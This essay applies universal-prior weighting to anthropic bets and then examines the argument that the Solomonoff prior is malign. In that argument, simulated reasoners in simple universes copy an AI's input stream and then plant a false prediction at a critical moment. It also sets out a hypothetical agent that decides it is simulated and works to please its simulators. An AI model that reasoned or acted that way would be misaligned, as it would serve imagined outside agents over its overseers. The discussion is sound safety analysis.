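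### Betting on the room number

Suppose each occupant may take a bet that pays 1 if she is in room 1 and costs 1 if she is in any other room. With equal shares, the bet is worth

1/10 × 1 − 9/10 × 1 = −0.8,

so a selfish occupant refuses. With the Elias gamma code, which gives room 1 a probability of 64/115, it is worth

64/115 × 1 − 51/115 × 1 ≈ +0.11,

so she accepts. The other nine reason the same way and accept too. One person wins 1 and nine lose 1, which leaves the ten of them 8 poorer in total.

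The group's loss doesn't prove that a selfish occupant made a mistake, since she never cared about the others and thinks she is probably the winner. An occupant who wants all ten to do well can reject the bet without knowing her room, because the group loses 8 if everyone accepts. But if she uses causal decision theory, she considers only how her own bet changes the total, and under the Elias gamma code she expects it to add 0.11. Ten altruists who reason this way will all accept, and the group will lose 8. Conitzer's proof that causal decision theory does well in additive games assumes thirder credences, which count every waking equally, so it doesn't apply to them.

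Under the universal distribution, the occupant should take the bet only if locators like the Elias gamma code get most of the weight. If we combine that code with four-bit room numbers and a random draw, and the instructions for all three are equally long, Room 1 has a probability of only about 0.26 and she refuses. She accepts only if the instructions for the Elias gamma code are about four bits shorter than the others.

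Carlsmith has a similar bet for one person who wakes twice, once in room 1 and once in room 2, with no memory of the other waking. Each waking cares only about itself. It can take a deal that wins $30 in room 1 and loses $70 in room 2. On his example machine, where each extra binary symbol divides the probability by three, room 1 has a probability of 75%. The deal is worth

0.75 × 30 − 0.25 × 70 = $5,

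and both wakings take it. With equal shares it is worth −$20. Each run of the experiment costs the two wakings $40 between them, and Carlsmith points out that they will go broke if it continues. He also notes that if the doors said 0 and 1, the two numbers would be equally long and the wakings would have equal probabilities. They would then turn the deal down, although nothing had changed except the labels.

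Carlsmith says he would not expect to walk out and find that he had been in room 1 three times out of four. A defender of universal weighting can reply that a tally of the wakings counts each of them once, and whether to count them that way is what is in dispute. The reply is consistent, but it is hard to see what would show the defender to be wrong, because whoever wakes can't remember earlier results.

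People who remember their earlier rooms can learn from them. Suppose that in every round the machine copies each person into ten new rooms, and everyone reads her number and keeps her memories. If someone has been in each room once after ten rounds, her list of rooms takes 48 bits in the Elias gamma code but only 40 bits in four-bit numbers, so programs that use four-bit numbers gain a factor of 2⁸ = 256 over those that use the gamma code. The universal distribution therefore moves her towards equal shares, as it does most of her copies. One copy in ten billion has been in room 1 every time, and she becomes more confident that she will be there again. So for most people, universal weighting disagrees most with equal counting on bets that happen only once or whose results they forget.

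### The thick computer

Locating people by room number is artificial, but locating them by physical position raises a similar question. Christiano imagines a computer two atoms thick that simulates a person. Slicing it down the middle would produce two computers, each one atom thick and running the same simulation.

Anyone who counts observers has to say how many exist before and after the cut. If there is one before and two after, slicing the computer creates a person, and Christiano asks when this happens. The two layers might have been able to run independently while still touching, so it isn't clear why contact should matter. He also considers two thin computers that occasionally compare their states and destroy themselves if they differ, and asks whether the comparison effectively destroys one copy.

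Universal weighting seems to avoid these questions. Suppose a locator takes L bits to pick out either layer. The thick computer contains two layers, so the simulated person has a weight of 2 × 2^(−L) both before and after the cut. But a person simulated on a computer only one atom thick has a weight of 2^(−L). The person on the thick computer therefore counts for twice as much as the same person on a thin one, although she can't feel the difference.

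Dai tests this result with a choice. Suppose you learn that you live on a computer two atoms thick. Its keeper will either move you to a computer one atom thick or toss a coin to decide whether to shut the simulation down. The move would halve your weight, while the coin toss would give you an even chance of keeping all of it or losing all of it. If each moment of your life is worth its weight times how good it is, the two options have the same expected value and you should be indifferent. Dai finds this counterintuitive, and thicker computers make it more so. On a computer a thousand atoms thick, losing all but one layer would be as bad as a 99.9% chance of being shut down, even though you wouldn't notice the loss.

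Dai's result depends on valuing an act by adding up weight times goodness over all moments. Someone who uses the weights only as probabilities of being at a given moment doesn't have to accept the result. She may think she is twice as likely to be on a given thick computer as on a given thin one, but she can't infer from this how bad it would be to lose a layer. As in Dai's copying puzzle, she can't use UDASSA to predict what she will experience next.

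The same sum affects how someone should use a limited supply of atoms. Suppose a builder has enough atoms for ten layers, each one atom thick, and can run either one person on a ten-layer computer or ten different people on separate one-layer computers. If all the layers are equally easy to locate and all the lives are equally good, both options have the same total value. A reader of Christiano's post objected that most of us would strongly prefer the ten different people.

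### Locators that follow a computer

Another reader of Christiano's post replied that a locator does not have to count atoms. Suppose a computer two atoms thick will lose a layer if a fair coin lands heads. If locators are plain positions, twice as many lead to the computer's inhabitant after tails as after heads, so she should give tails a probability of 2/3. But a locator could instead find the computer at an early time and then follow it as it changes. Losing a layer would barely affect the length of such a locator, so she would give heads and tails about 1/2 each. She would also much prefer losing a layer to Dai's coin toss.

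This locator still gives the result Christiano wanted when a computer is sliced in half. The program then needs one more bit to specify which half to follow, so each half gets half of the original weight and the total is unchanged.

However, suppose someone peels off a layer and lets it run by itself for a second before destroying it. For that second there are two computers, and the locator may need an extra bit to follow the surviving one, which would halve its weight. If the layer instead crumbled as it came off, the surviving computer would keep nearly all its weight. So we still have to ask exactly when one computer becomes two, which is the question Christiano wanted to avoid.

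A locator could also search for the circuit's pattern and ignore its number of atoms. Carlsmith's complaint that nobody knows the shortest locator applies here too, and he suggests sampling from computers or causal structures instead of positions. He adds that a vague boundary may be tolerable even where something important depends on it, as philosophers accept in many other areas. The thick computer therefore gives us little reason to adopt universal weighting, because we have to choose a locator before we get an answer, and the one that gives Christiano's answer also gives the result that Dai finds hard to accept.

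### The value of a repeated experience

The builder's choice suggests that we may value a second copy of an experience less than the first. In *Probabilities are not the right concept*, David Matolcsi (2026) shows how this can affect betting odds. At each waking, Sleeping Beauty chooses between getting a piece of chocolate if the coin landed heads and getting a piece if a random number between 0 and 1 is below p. Matolcsi asks what value of p would make her indifferent.

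If eating the same chocolate twice and forgetting it both times is twice as good as eating it once, p is 1/3. If having the experience twice is no better than having it once, Beauty only wants to maximise the chance that it happens at all. Betting on heads gives her a chance of 1/2. If the random numbers at the two wakings are independent, the other option gives her a chance of

½ × p + ½ × (1 − (1 − p)²),

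which equals 1/2 when p is about 0.382. If the second piece of chocolate is worth something but less than the first, p is somewhere in between. In the ten-room case, the corresponding values of p are 1/11 and about 0.165.

Someone who thinks a repeated experience adds nothing has no reason to prefer a thick computer, however its locator works. But Christiano warns that counting each distinct experience only once causes serious problems with Boltzmann brains. If random fluctuations produce every possible experience, nothing we do can add a new one. Universal weighting avoids this problem because an ordinary life can still matter even if a fluctuation has produced the same experiences.

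### Weights as concern

Dai came to doubt that an agent needs a probability for its location. In *against UD+ASSA, part 1*, Dai (2007) imagines that a mad scientist has scanned your brain and trapped you in a simulation. The scientist rolls a fair ten-sided die and, if it lands on 0, makes 90 copies of you. You then have to guess whether it landed on 0, and he will support your family if you guess correctly. If he has made the copies, all 91 of you give the same answer.

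One of the die's ten possible results, 0, leaves 91 people in your position, and each of the other nine leaves one, so under the absolute self-selection assumption your probability for 0 is 91/100. Dai would still bet against 0, because that bet supports his family in nine of the ten possible outcomes, rather than one. His own copies don't affect his choice, because they receive none of the money.

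Hal Finney replied that if the copies lived separate lives for several days, it would be compelling to think that you were probably one of the 91, but you would still bet against 0 for your family's sake. He took this to show that the thought experiment was flawed, since even people who accept the 91% would ignore it. Dai drew the opposite conclusion and asked why anyone should calculate a probability and then ignore it. Another participant pointed out that the right answer changes if the prize is for you alone. If every copy with the right answer gets a chocolate and you want as many chocolates as possible, betting on 0 wins 91 in one outcome, while betting against 0 wins one in each of the other nine.

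In *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?*, Dai considers four interpretations of the weights that a prior gives to possible worlds:

- One world is real, and the weights are beliefs about which one.
- All the worlds are real, and the weights are beliefs about which one I am in.
- Some worlds are more real than others, and the weights measure how real they are.
- All the worlds are real, and the weights measure how much I care about each one.

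He finds something arbitrary in all of them. A prior should represent complete ignorance, but the universal distribution already contains information about which machine we chose, and he asks where that information came from. He leans towards the interpretation in terms of concern because arbitrariness is least of a problem there, since we don't usually ask people to justify everything they value. He admits that this may just add another hard problem about values to those we already have.

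In an updateless theory, the agent multiplies weights by utilities when it chooses a policy, so the result is the same whether the weights represent belief or care. Dai calls one combination of his two ideas updateless decision theory with a universal measure of care. Under this theory, the agent picks the policy that does the most good, weighting the good done to each observer-moment by the weight that the universal distribution assigns to it.

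### The same disagreement without beliefs

Two updateless agents have to choose a policy for the ten rooms after tails. They agree that there are ten people, that one will win the bet and nine will lose it, and that everyone will make the same choice. One agent gives each person a tenth of its concern, so accepting is worth −0.8. The other uses the Elias gamma weights, so accepting is worth about +0.11. They disagree about whether to accept, although they agree on the facts and neither has a belief about which room it is in.

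An agent that uses universal weights as degrees of concern disagrees with equal counting about more choices than a selfish occupant who uses the same weights as probabilities. Once the occupant sees a 7 on her door, she is certain of her room, and the weights no longer affect her choices. The agent still cares 16 times as much about the person in room 1 as about the person in room 7, even when everyone knows who is in which room. It would take 1 unit of welfare from the person in room 7 to give the person in room 1 anything more than 1/16 of a unit.

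Carlsmith compares universal weighting's unequal concern for people to prejudice. He imagines apologising to a man in room 100 for giving a lollipop to the person in room 1 instead of saving the man's arm. On Carlsmith's machine, the number 100 takes six more symbols than the number 1, so the weights differ by a factor of 3⁶ = 729. Universal weighting therefore favours giving the lollipop unless losing an arm is at least 729 times as bad as missing a lollipop. Yet the length of the man's room number doesn't affect how much he suffers. Carlsmith accepts that someone could consistently have these values, but he asks how you would feel about having chosen this policy for your own sake if you turned out to be in room 100.

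Weighting concern by program length also gives people a reason to make themselves easier to locate. Suppose a landmark next to a hospital would shorten every patient's shortest locator by one bit. If those locators supply nearly all of the patients' weight, building the landmark would almost double how much the patients matter, so it would be worth about as much as doubling each patient's welfare. In *An attempted synthesis on probabilities and infinities*, Matolcsi rejects weighting all concern by simplicity, partly on the grounds that any formally defined weighting would be open to tricks such as an "obelisk-race".

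### What concern can and cannot justify

An agent that treats the weights as measures of how much it cares is free to change them. Dai suggests that how much we care about an observer-moment could be related to its universal weight without being equal to it. Human values are complicated, so there is no reason to expect this one to be as simple as possible. A simulated person could then care a lot about whether she goes on living and very little about the thickness of her computer, and could choose to be thinned rather than risk the coin toss. This removes the unpleasant result, but the universal distribution no longer determines what she should do, because she first has to decide which of its weights she agrees with.

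The success of simple theories in science gives us a reason to expect the world to be simple, but not to care less about someone who is hard to describe. Matolcsi thinks that people find a simplicity prior appealing because they have already seen physics work. If the weights are just values, he finds weighting universes by simplicity about as compelling as ranking them by how dramatic they are and giving them weights of 1/2, 1/4 and so on. He gives only about 0.1% of his concern to distributions based on mathematical simplicity.

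A reader of *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?* asked why he shouldn't care only about worlds where everything turns out as he wishes. Dai answered that the reader presumably cares about other worlds too, just as he doesn't change his utility function to make everything infinitely good. The reader thought this was a good point but still wondered what he would actually experience. He had tried wishful thinking when he was younger, and it had failed. That failure seems to be evidence about which kind of world he lives in rather than about what he cares about.

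A bet from Dai (2001), in *relevance of the real measure*, shows how much depends on this. There are two possible universes, A with a measure of 0.9 and B with a measure of 0.1, and their histories are identical until an experiment takes place. You can bet $10 at even odds on the result that occurs in A. The standard answer is to take the bet because A has greater measure, which makes it worth

0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 = $8.

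If both universes are real and the weights only describe how much someone cares about each, a person who cares about them equally will be indifferent to the bet without error. *PSA*, a post about measures over possible worlds, objects that a caring measure seems unmotivated, because our probabilities shouldn't depend entirely on what we prefer. It also rejects a simplicity prior, partly because it would make us care more about people who are easier to find.

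### Keeping infinite sums finite

Unequal concern is most attractive when there are infinitely many people. Suppose one policy gives 1 unit of welfare to everyone in an endless row of rooms and another gives everyone 2 units. If everyone counts equally, both totals are infinite, so comparing them gives us no reason to prefer the second policy. The Elias gamma weights add up to 1 over the whole row, so the weighted totals are 1 and 2. If everyone's welfare is between −B and B, the weighted total is too.

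Without a bound on individual welfare, the total can again be infinite, even though the weights add up to 1. Rooms whose numbers have d binary digits have a combined weight of 2^(−d). If everyone in those rooms gets 2^d units of welfare, each value of d contributes 2^(−d) × 2^d = 1 to the total, and there are infinitely many values of d.

The finite totals also have a drawback. Room 1 has a weight of 1/2, and so do all the other rooms together, so giving 1 unit to the person in room 1 is exactly as good as giving 1 unit to each of the infinitely many people in the other rooms. Some inequality is unavoidable in an endless row, but the weights don't have to come from program lengths, and several sets of weights can be combined. Matolcsi divides his concern among many distributions and caps the value he can get from each. If he gives 2% to one that covers all of space and time, its share stays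 at 2% even if he discovers a hundred times as many stars.

A selfish person in the endless row also needs unequal shares to price some very ordinary bets. Suppose she can win 1 if her room number is odd and lose 1 if it is even. This looks like an even bet, but SSA and SIA can't put a price on it. The Elias gamma code gives the odd rooms a total weight of

1/2 + 1/8 + 1/16 + 1/32 + … = 3/4,

so the bet is worth 3/4 − 1/4 = 0.5 and she should accept.

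The weak anthropic principle gives no credences about rooms, so by itself it doesn't determine whether she should take this bet or the one in the ten rooms. It does settle some bets when the occupants don't know how the coin landed. If heads has a probability of 1/2, the probability of being in room 1 is at least 1/2, because after heads the only person is in that room. A ticket that pays 1 in room 1 is therefore worth buying at any price below 1/2, but the principle doesn't determine whether to buy it at higher prices.

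The table shows what a selfish agent who considers only her own bet should do under each method. SSA uses everyone the machine creates as the reference class, and universal weighting uses the Elias gamma code for rooms. For the thick computer, she values her future in proportion to its weight or, if she counts observers, to their number.

| Choice | Weak principle alone | SSA | SIA | Universal weighting |
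|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten rooms, coin unknown: highest price for a ticket that pays 1 in room 1 | At least 1/2; no advice above that | 11/20 | 2/11 | 128/179, or about 0.72 |
| Ten rooms, after tails: win 1 in room 1, lose 1 elsewhere | No advice | Refuse | Refuse | Accept |
| Thick computer: lose one of two layers, or risk shutdown on a coin toss | No advice | No advice until we decide whether each layer is an observer | No advice until we decide whether each layer is an observer | Indifferent if locators give positions; lose the layer if they follow the computer |
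| Endless row: win 1 in an odd room, lose 1 in an even room | No advice | No advice | No advice | Accept |

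## Agents that predict their input with the universal prior

In the bets so far, everyone knew the terms in advance. An artificial agent might instead use the universal distribution to predict each new input from all its earlier ones, and act on those predictions. Its predictions then depend on every program that reproduces its past input. Some of those programs simulate worlds with people in them, and Christiano has argued that these people may have a reason to interfere with the agent's predictions.

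### Agents outside and inside the world

The standard example is AIXI, an idealised agent that Marcus Hutter designed. AIXI treats the world as an unknown program that receives its actions and sends back observations and rewards. It gives shorter programs more weight, as Solomonoff induction does, and drops any that would not have sent what it has received. It then chooses the action with the highest expected total reward, averaging over the remaining programs.

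A program can change AIXI's choice without having most of the weight. Suppose two programs remain and one is three bits longer than the other, so its share is 1/9. According to the shorter program, pressing a button brings a reward of 1. According to the longer one, it brings a loss of 20. Pressing is worth

8/9 × 1 − 1/9 × 20 ≈ −1.33,

so AIXI leaves the button alone if doing nothing is worth 0.

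The worlds AIXI considers are computable programs, and AIXI isn't computable, so none of them can contain it. Its prior also includes no assumption that its inputs reach it through a physical object. It could learn that falling anvils crush computers without concluding that an anvil dropped on its own computer would end its calculations.

The alternative treats the whole world, including the agent, as the output of one program. This embedded prior still gives simple worlds more weight, but the agent also conditions on the world containing observers. Its supporters think it fits what we see better. A preference for short programs alone might lead us to expect a nearly empty universe. Our laws of physics seem more complicated than such a universe would need, though perhaps not much more complicated than observers require. We also find brains that seem to contain our own thoughts, which would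 be an odd coincidence if the world were only a source of our inputs.

However, conditioning on observers only removes some worlds from consideration. An embedded agent still needs something like a locator to predict its next input.

### Reasoners inside the programs

Christiano published his argument in a 2016 blog post. Suppose we connect a camera to an AI, use the universal prior to predict what the camera will record, and rely on the predictions for important economic decisions. One program for the camera's data, which I will call the direct program, simulates our universe and reads off the bits at the camera. Its locator is long because nothing in physics singles out this camera.

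A rival program simulates a different universe with simple laws, for long enough that intelligent life spreads through it. The inhabitants work out their physics and realise that a short program generates their universe, so whatever happens there has some weight in the universal prior. If they care about other universes, they can look for people who use this prior to make important decisions, and try to predict those people's data. They write their predictions somewhere easy to specify, such as a particular cell of a grid.

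The rival program outputs whatever is in that place, and it keeps its weight as long as the output matches our camera's data. Then, at an important moment, the inhabitants write a false prediction there to influence what we do.

Mark Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* compares this to a programming language in which you have to type every letter of a command ten times. The shortest way to write almost any program in this language is to put ordinary Python code in quotation marks and call a command that runs it. If the language had security features that Python lacks, most short programs would bypass them. Similarly, the shortest program for our data might work by simulating another universe. The simulation can take any amount of time, because the universal prior doesn't depend on running time.

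Xu points out that a program that predicts correctly and then lies need not be longer than one that always predicts correctly, because the decision to lie is made by the inhabitants of the world it simulates. The program contains only their physics, a starting state and a rule for reading the output, with no separate instruction to lie.

### What the error bound allows

The theorems about Solomonoff induction do not rule this out. If the direct program takes 1,000 bits, dominance guarantees that the universal prior gives the camera's whole record a probability of at least 2^(−1000). If we measure each error by −log₂ of the probability the prior gave to what happened, the errors add up to at most 1,000 bits.

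A prediction that gives the truth a probability of only 1/1,024 adds 10 bits of loss, so the bound allows a hundred such mistakes. It doesn't limit when they happen, and the inhabitants may need only one to get what they want. Once they have lied, the data contradict the rival program and it drops out. The bound is therefore enough for an agent that wants good predictions on average, but it doesn't protect one that is about to make an irreversible decision.

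This part of the argument is mathematical, but the rest depends on whether the rival programs are short enough to have much weight when the agent decides.

### Counting the bits

Suppose the direct program takes 100 bits to specify one data stream, including the world it belongs to. The rival has to specify its own simple universe in which reasoners develop, a rule for reading the output, and a history in which the inhabitants take up this project and guess the output rule correctly. Let c be the total number of bits these three parts take.

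The inhabitants want to copy only data streams that feed important decisions by people who use the universal prior, not streams such as the changing temperature of a dust cloud. If the streams they want have one part in 2⁵⁰ of the total weight, specifying that they chose ours takes another 50 bits. The rival is then c + 50 bits long, and its weight is 2^(50 − c) times the direct program's. If they instead chose at random from every data stream in every simple world, specifying that they chose ours would take another 100 bits, and the rival would always be longer than the direct program.

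| Bits for the rival's world, reasoners and output rule (c) | Length of the rival | Odds |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 80 | About a million to one for the rival |
| 50 | 100 | Even |
| 70 | 120 | About a million to one for the direct program |

Supporters of the argument call the 50-bit saving an anthropic update. The inhabitants know that their predictions matter only if somebody uses them for an important decision, so they assume that somebody does. The direct program contains no such assumption and has to specify the camera's stream among all data streams.

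Conditioning only on the existence of observers would not provide this saving, because the direct program's world and the rival's world both contain observers and their relative weights would stay the same. Conditioning on the fact that the agent's input belongs to an observer would save the direct program 30 bits if one part in 2³⁰ of the weight belongs to such streams. If the agent could condition on everything the inhabitants assume, the direct program would save all 50 bits and have the greater weight for any positive c. The rival's advantage therefore comes from facts about the agent's situation that the agent may know but hasn't built into its prior.

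The actual numbers are very uncertain. The prior depends on the choice of machine, and Xu guesses that between one in a million and one in a billion universes use a version that favours the inhabitants' universe. He also guesses that one decision in a thousand is important. Together, these two guesses would give a saving of 30 to 40 bits.

Xu estimates the rival's length using Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by a simple rule. Programmers have written it in 6 to 96 bytes, depending on the language. Xu takes the lowest figure and adds 8 bytes for a starting pattern that leads to intelligent life and 2 for the output rule. The total is 16 bytes, or 128 bits, though he allows for anything from 10 to 1,000 bytes. He thinks the observations behind an important decision would contain at least a million bytes of information, far more than any length in that range.

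I don't think these figures show that the rival wins. Xu extrapolated the 8 bytes from a 10-cell pattern that grows forever and, in a related game, a 12-cell pattern that copies itself. Neither resembles intelligent life. A short program can also produce a million bytes of data, so we can't infer the length of the direct program from the amount of data. If the inhabitants saved only 30 to 40 bits, a rival that needed 128 would lose easily. They may save many more by ignoring streams that don't belong to observers, but nobody knows how many.

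### Reaching the output

One critic denies that programs like the rival make up most of the prior. In the usual definition, the machine writes its output on a separate tape that it can't read back. Nothing inside the simulated universe depends on this tape, so the inhabitants can't find out what is on it or which events affect it. For every program that outputs 1 when a certain cell is full, an equally long one outputs 0 in the same case. The critic thinks sensible inhabitants would not put much effort into influencing the output when they could only guess how. They would also have good reason not to tamper with the output if they believed that someone was running their universe only while it matched her data.

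Christiano answers that the inhabitants can try many output channels at once. They could encode their message in high-energy experiments, build enormous structures, or make huge numbers of identical recordings. A program that reads their code the wrong way round produces the wrong data and is ruled out, so it never misleads anyone. The direct program also needs a suitable output rule, and the makers of our camera did nothing to make its data easy to read. He adds that it is enough for someone to base decisions on reasoning about the prior, even if nobody is running the inhabitants' universe.

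The rival can outweigh the direct program even if the inhabitants are unlikely to try this. If there is only a 1% chance that they do, the rival needs about 7 more bits. If it would otherwise have had 1,000 times the weight of the direct program, it still has 10 times the weight, or 91% of their combined weight.

The critic's better objection is that a program could make the anthropic update without any inhabitants. It could search simulated worlds for data streams that feed important decisions, and output one of them. This honest program would get the same saving as the rival and would have no reason to lie. The critic's best guess is that it needs 30 bits of instructions. For the rival, he guesses:

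- 18 bits for reasoners to develop
- 18 bits for the output not to have started before they can control it
- 40 bits for them to guess a channel correctly
- 15 bits for them to decide to copy important streams
- 5 bits for them to decide to lie

These add up to 96 bits, which would give the honest program an enormous advantage. But the critic's own estimates add up to between 47 and 277 bits for the rival, which overlaps with his range of 18 to 100 bits for the honest program. Christiano thinks an "important decision" is harder to define in a program than a conspicuous place where inhabitants could leave a message. Both sides agree that the shorter program gets more weight, but nobody has written either program.

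### A prior that nobody can compute

Another objection is that the inhabitants can't calculate what someone who uses the universal prior will do, because they live inside a program and no program can compute that prior. If she uses a computable approximation instead, they may be able to simulate her, but then they have to influence the approximation. A practical approximation has to give answers in a reasonable time, so it will probably penalise slow programs, including the rival, which has to simulate the whole history of a universe before it makes a useful prediction.

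The inhabitants' simulation of her is also circular if her approximation runs the program that contains them. The simulation then has to include a slower copy of the inhabitants, so they can't use it to look up what they will do next.

Defenders reply that people often influence a process without simulating all of it. An expert who wants to sway a government can guess which arguments will impress officials without building a copy of the government and its other advisers. This is a fair reply to the claim that such influence is impossible in principle. But the rival has to match the camera's record about as well as the direct program does, which requires far more than a general idea of how people behave.

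Limiting programs' running time may help, but it does not remove the problem. A comment on *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* considers a computable version of Solomonoff induction that includes only programs up to a fixed length and running time. This version keeps a similar error bound relative to any predictor within those limits, but the bound still restricts only the total error. Another commenter notes that the time limit would usually exclude an exact simulation of our universe, leaving only programs that take shortcuts. Xu adds that even a fast program might work by searching for other programs and running them, and some of those could have aims of their own.

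The concern extends beyond the exact universal prior. In *Better priors as a safety problem*, Christiano argues that fitting a neural network also implicitly uses a "wrong" prior, which he considers a problem for AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people want. That claim needs separate support because the estimates above are about mixtures of all programs.

### Interference or good reasoning

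Even if rivals had most of the weight, that might not be a flaw in the prior. If people in simple universes run enough simulations of us, we may well be in one, and a good reasoner should take that into account. *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* describes this as its author's earlier view.

The post also quotes a calculation by Dai. Suppose a planet and a civilisation of simulators are in universes with the same physics and equally long descriptions of their starting conditions. The simulators build a trillion replicas of the planet, with hidden machines that can interfere at important moments. If each replica is as easy to locate as the original, the replicas together have a trillion times its weight. Someone on the planet should then expect physics to fail at any moment. Kraft's inequality limits the replicas' total advantage, measured in bits, to the length of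 the original planet's locator, but that locator may be long.

The author came to think that the prior does contain a mistake. Solomonoff induction doesn't assume that anything in the world is computing its predictions. It doesn't favor an input from a robot's sensor over one from inside a star, so it takes extra bits to explain why the input comes from a decision maker. But we already know that anything making predictions about our universe is part of it. The simulators' hypothesis therefore gains weight by explaining a fact that should need no explanation.

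A reviewer of Xu's post reaches a similar diagnosis through a story in which wizards summon a highly intelligent being to save their world. The being wonders why it is itself rather than a milkmaid or a clump of seawater, and concludes that simulators must have chosen its point of view. It then sets out to please them. The reviewer thinks this could happen to any powerful agent that prefers simple explanations and states its hypotheses in terms of its own inputs, even if it has limited computing power.

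If this diagnosis is right, the agent has to regard itself as part of the world. But an embedded prior that conditions only on the existence of observers would not remove the rival's advantage, as the 100-bit example showed. The agent would have to condition on being a particular kind of decision maker, so it would need some way to recognise itself inside a simulated world. Dai left a similar problem open when he asked which programs count as copies of an agent.

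The post's author still guesses that the prior is probably not malign in practice. For it to be malign, the simulators' universe has to be simple, produce life fairly early and have a lot of computing power. Its inhabitants have to care strongly about influencing other universes, and may have to coordinate with others with the same goal. Each important moment that passes without interference also counts against the programs that predicted interference then. Dai replies that simulators could keep restarting from an untouched copy, so their total weight need not fall. But a program for such a simulation must also specify when the simulators interfere. Only a limited number of moments have short descriptions, so the author expects the threat to fade, though perhaps after many years.

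An agent might try to protect itself by changing how it makes decisions. An updateless agent could choose as if nobody were simulating it, because its choices may matter far more in the worlds where that is true. Another commenter on the post suggests that an agent could refuse to do what simulators want, which would give them less reason to simulate it. The reply is that a decision theory needs a model of the situation, and the agent gets that model from its prior. If the prior predicts that most actions will lead to disaster, the agent has no other beliefs that would justify ignoring the prediction.
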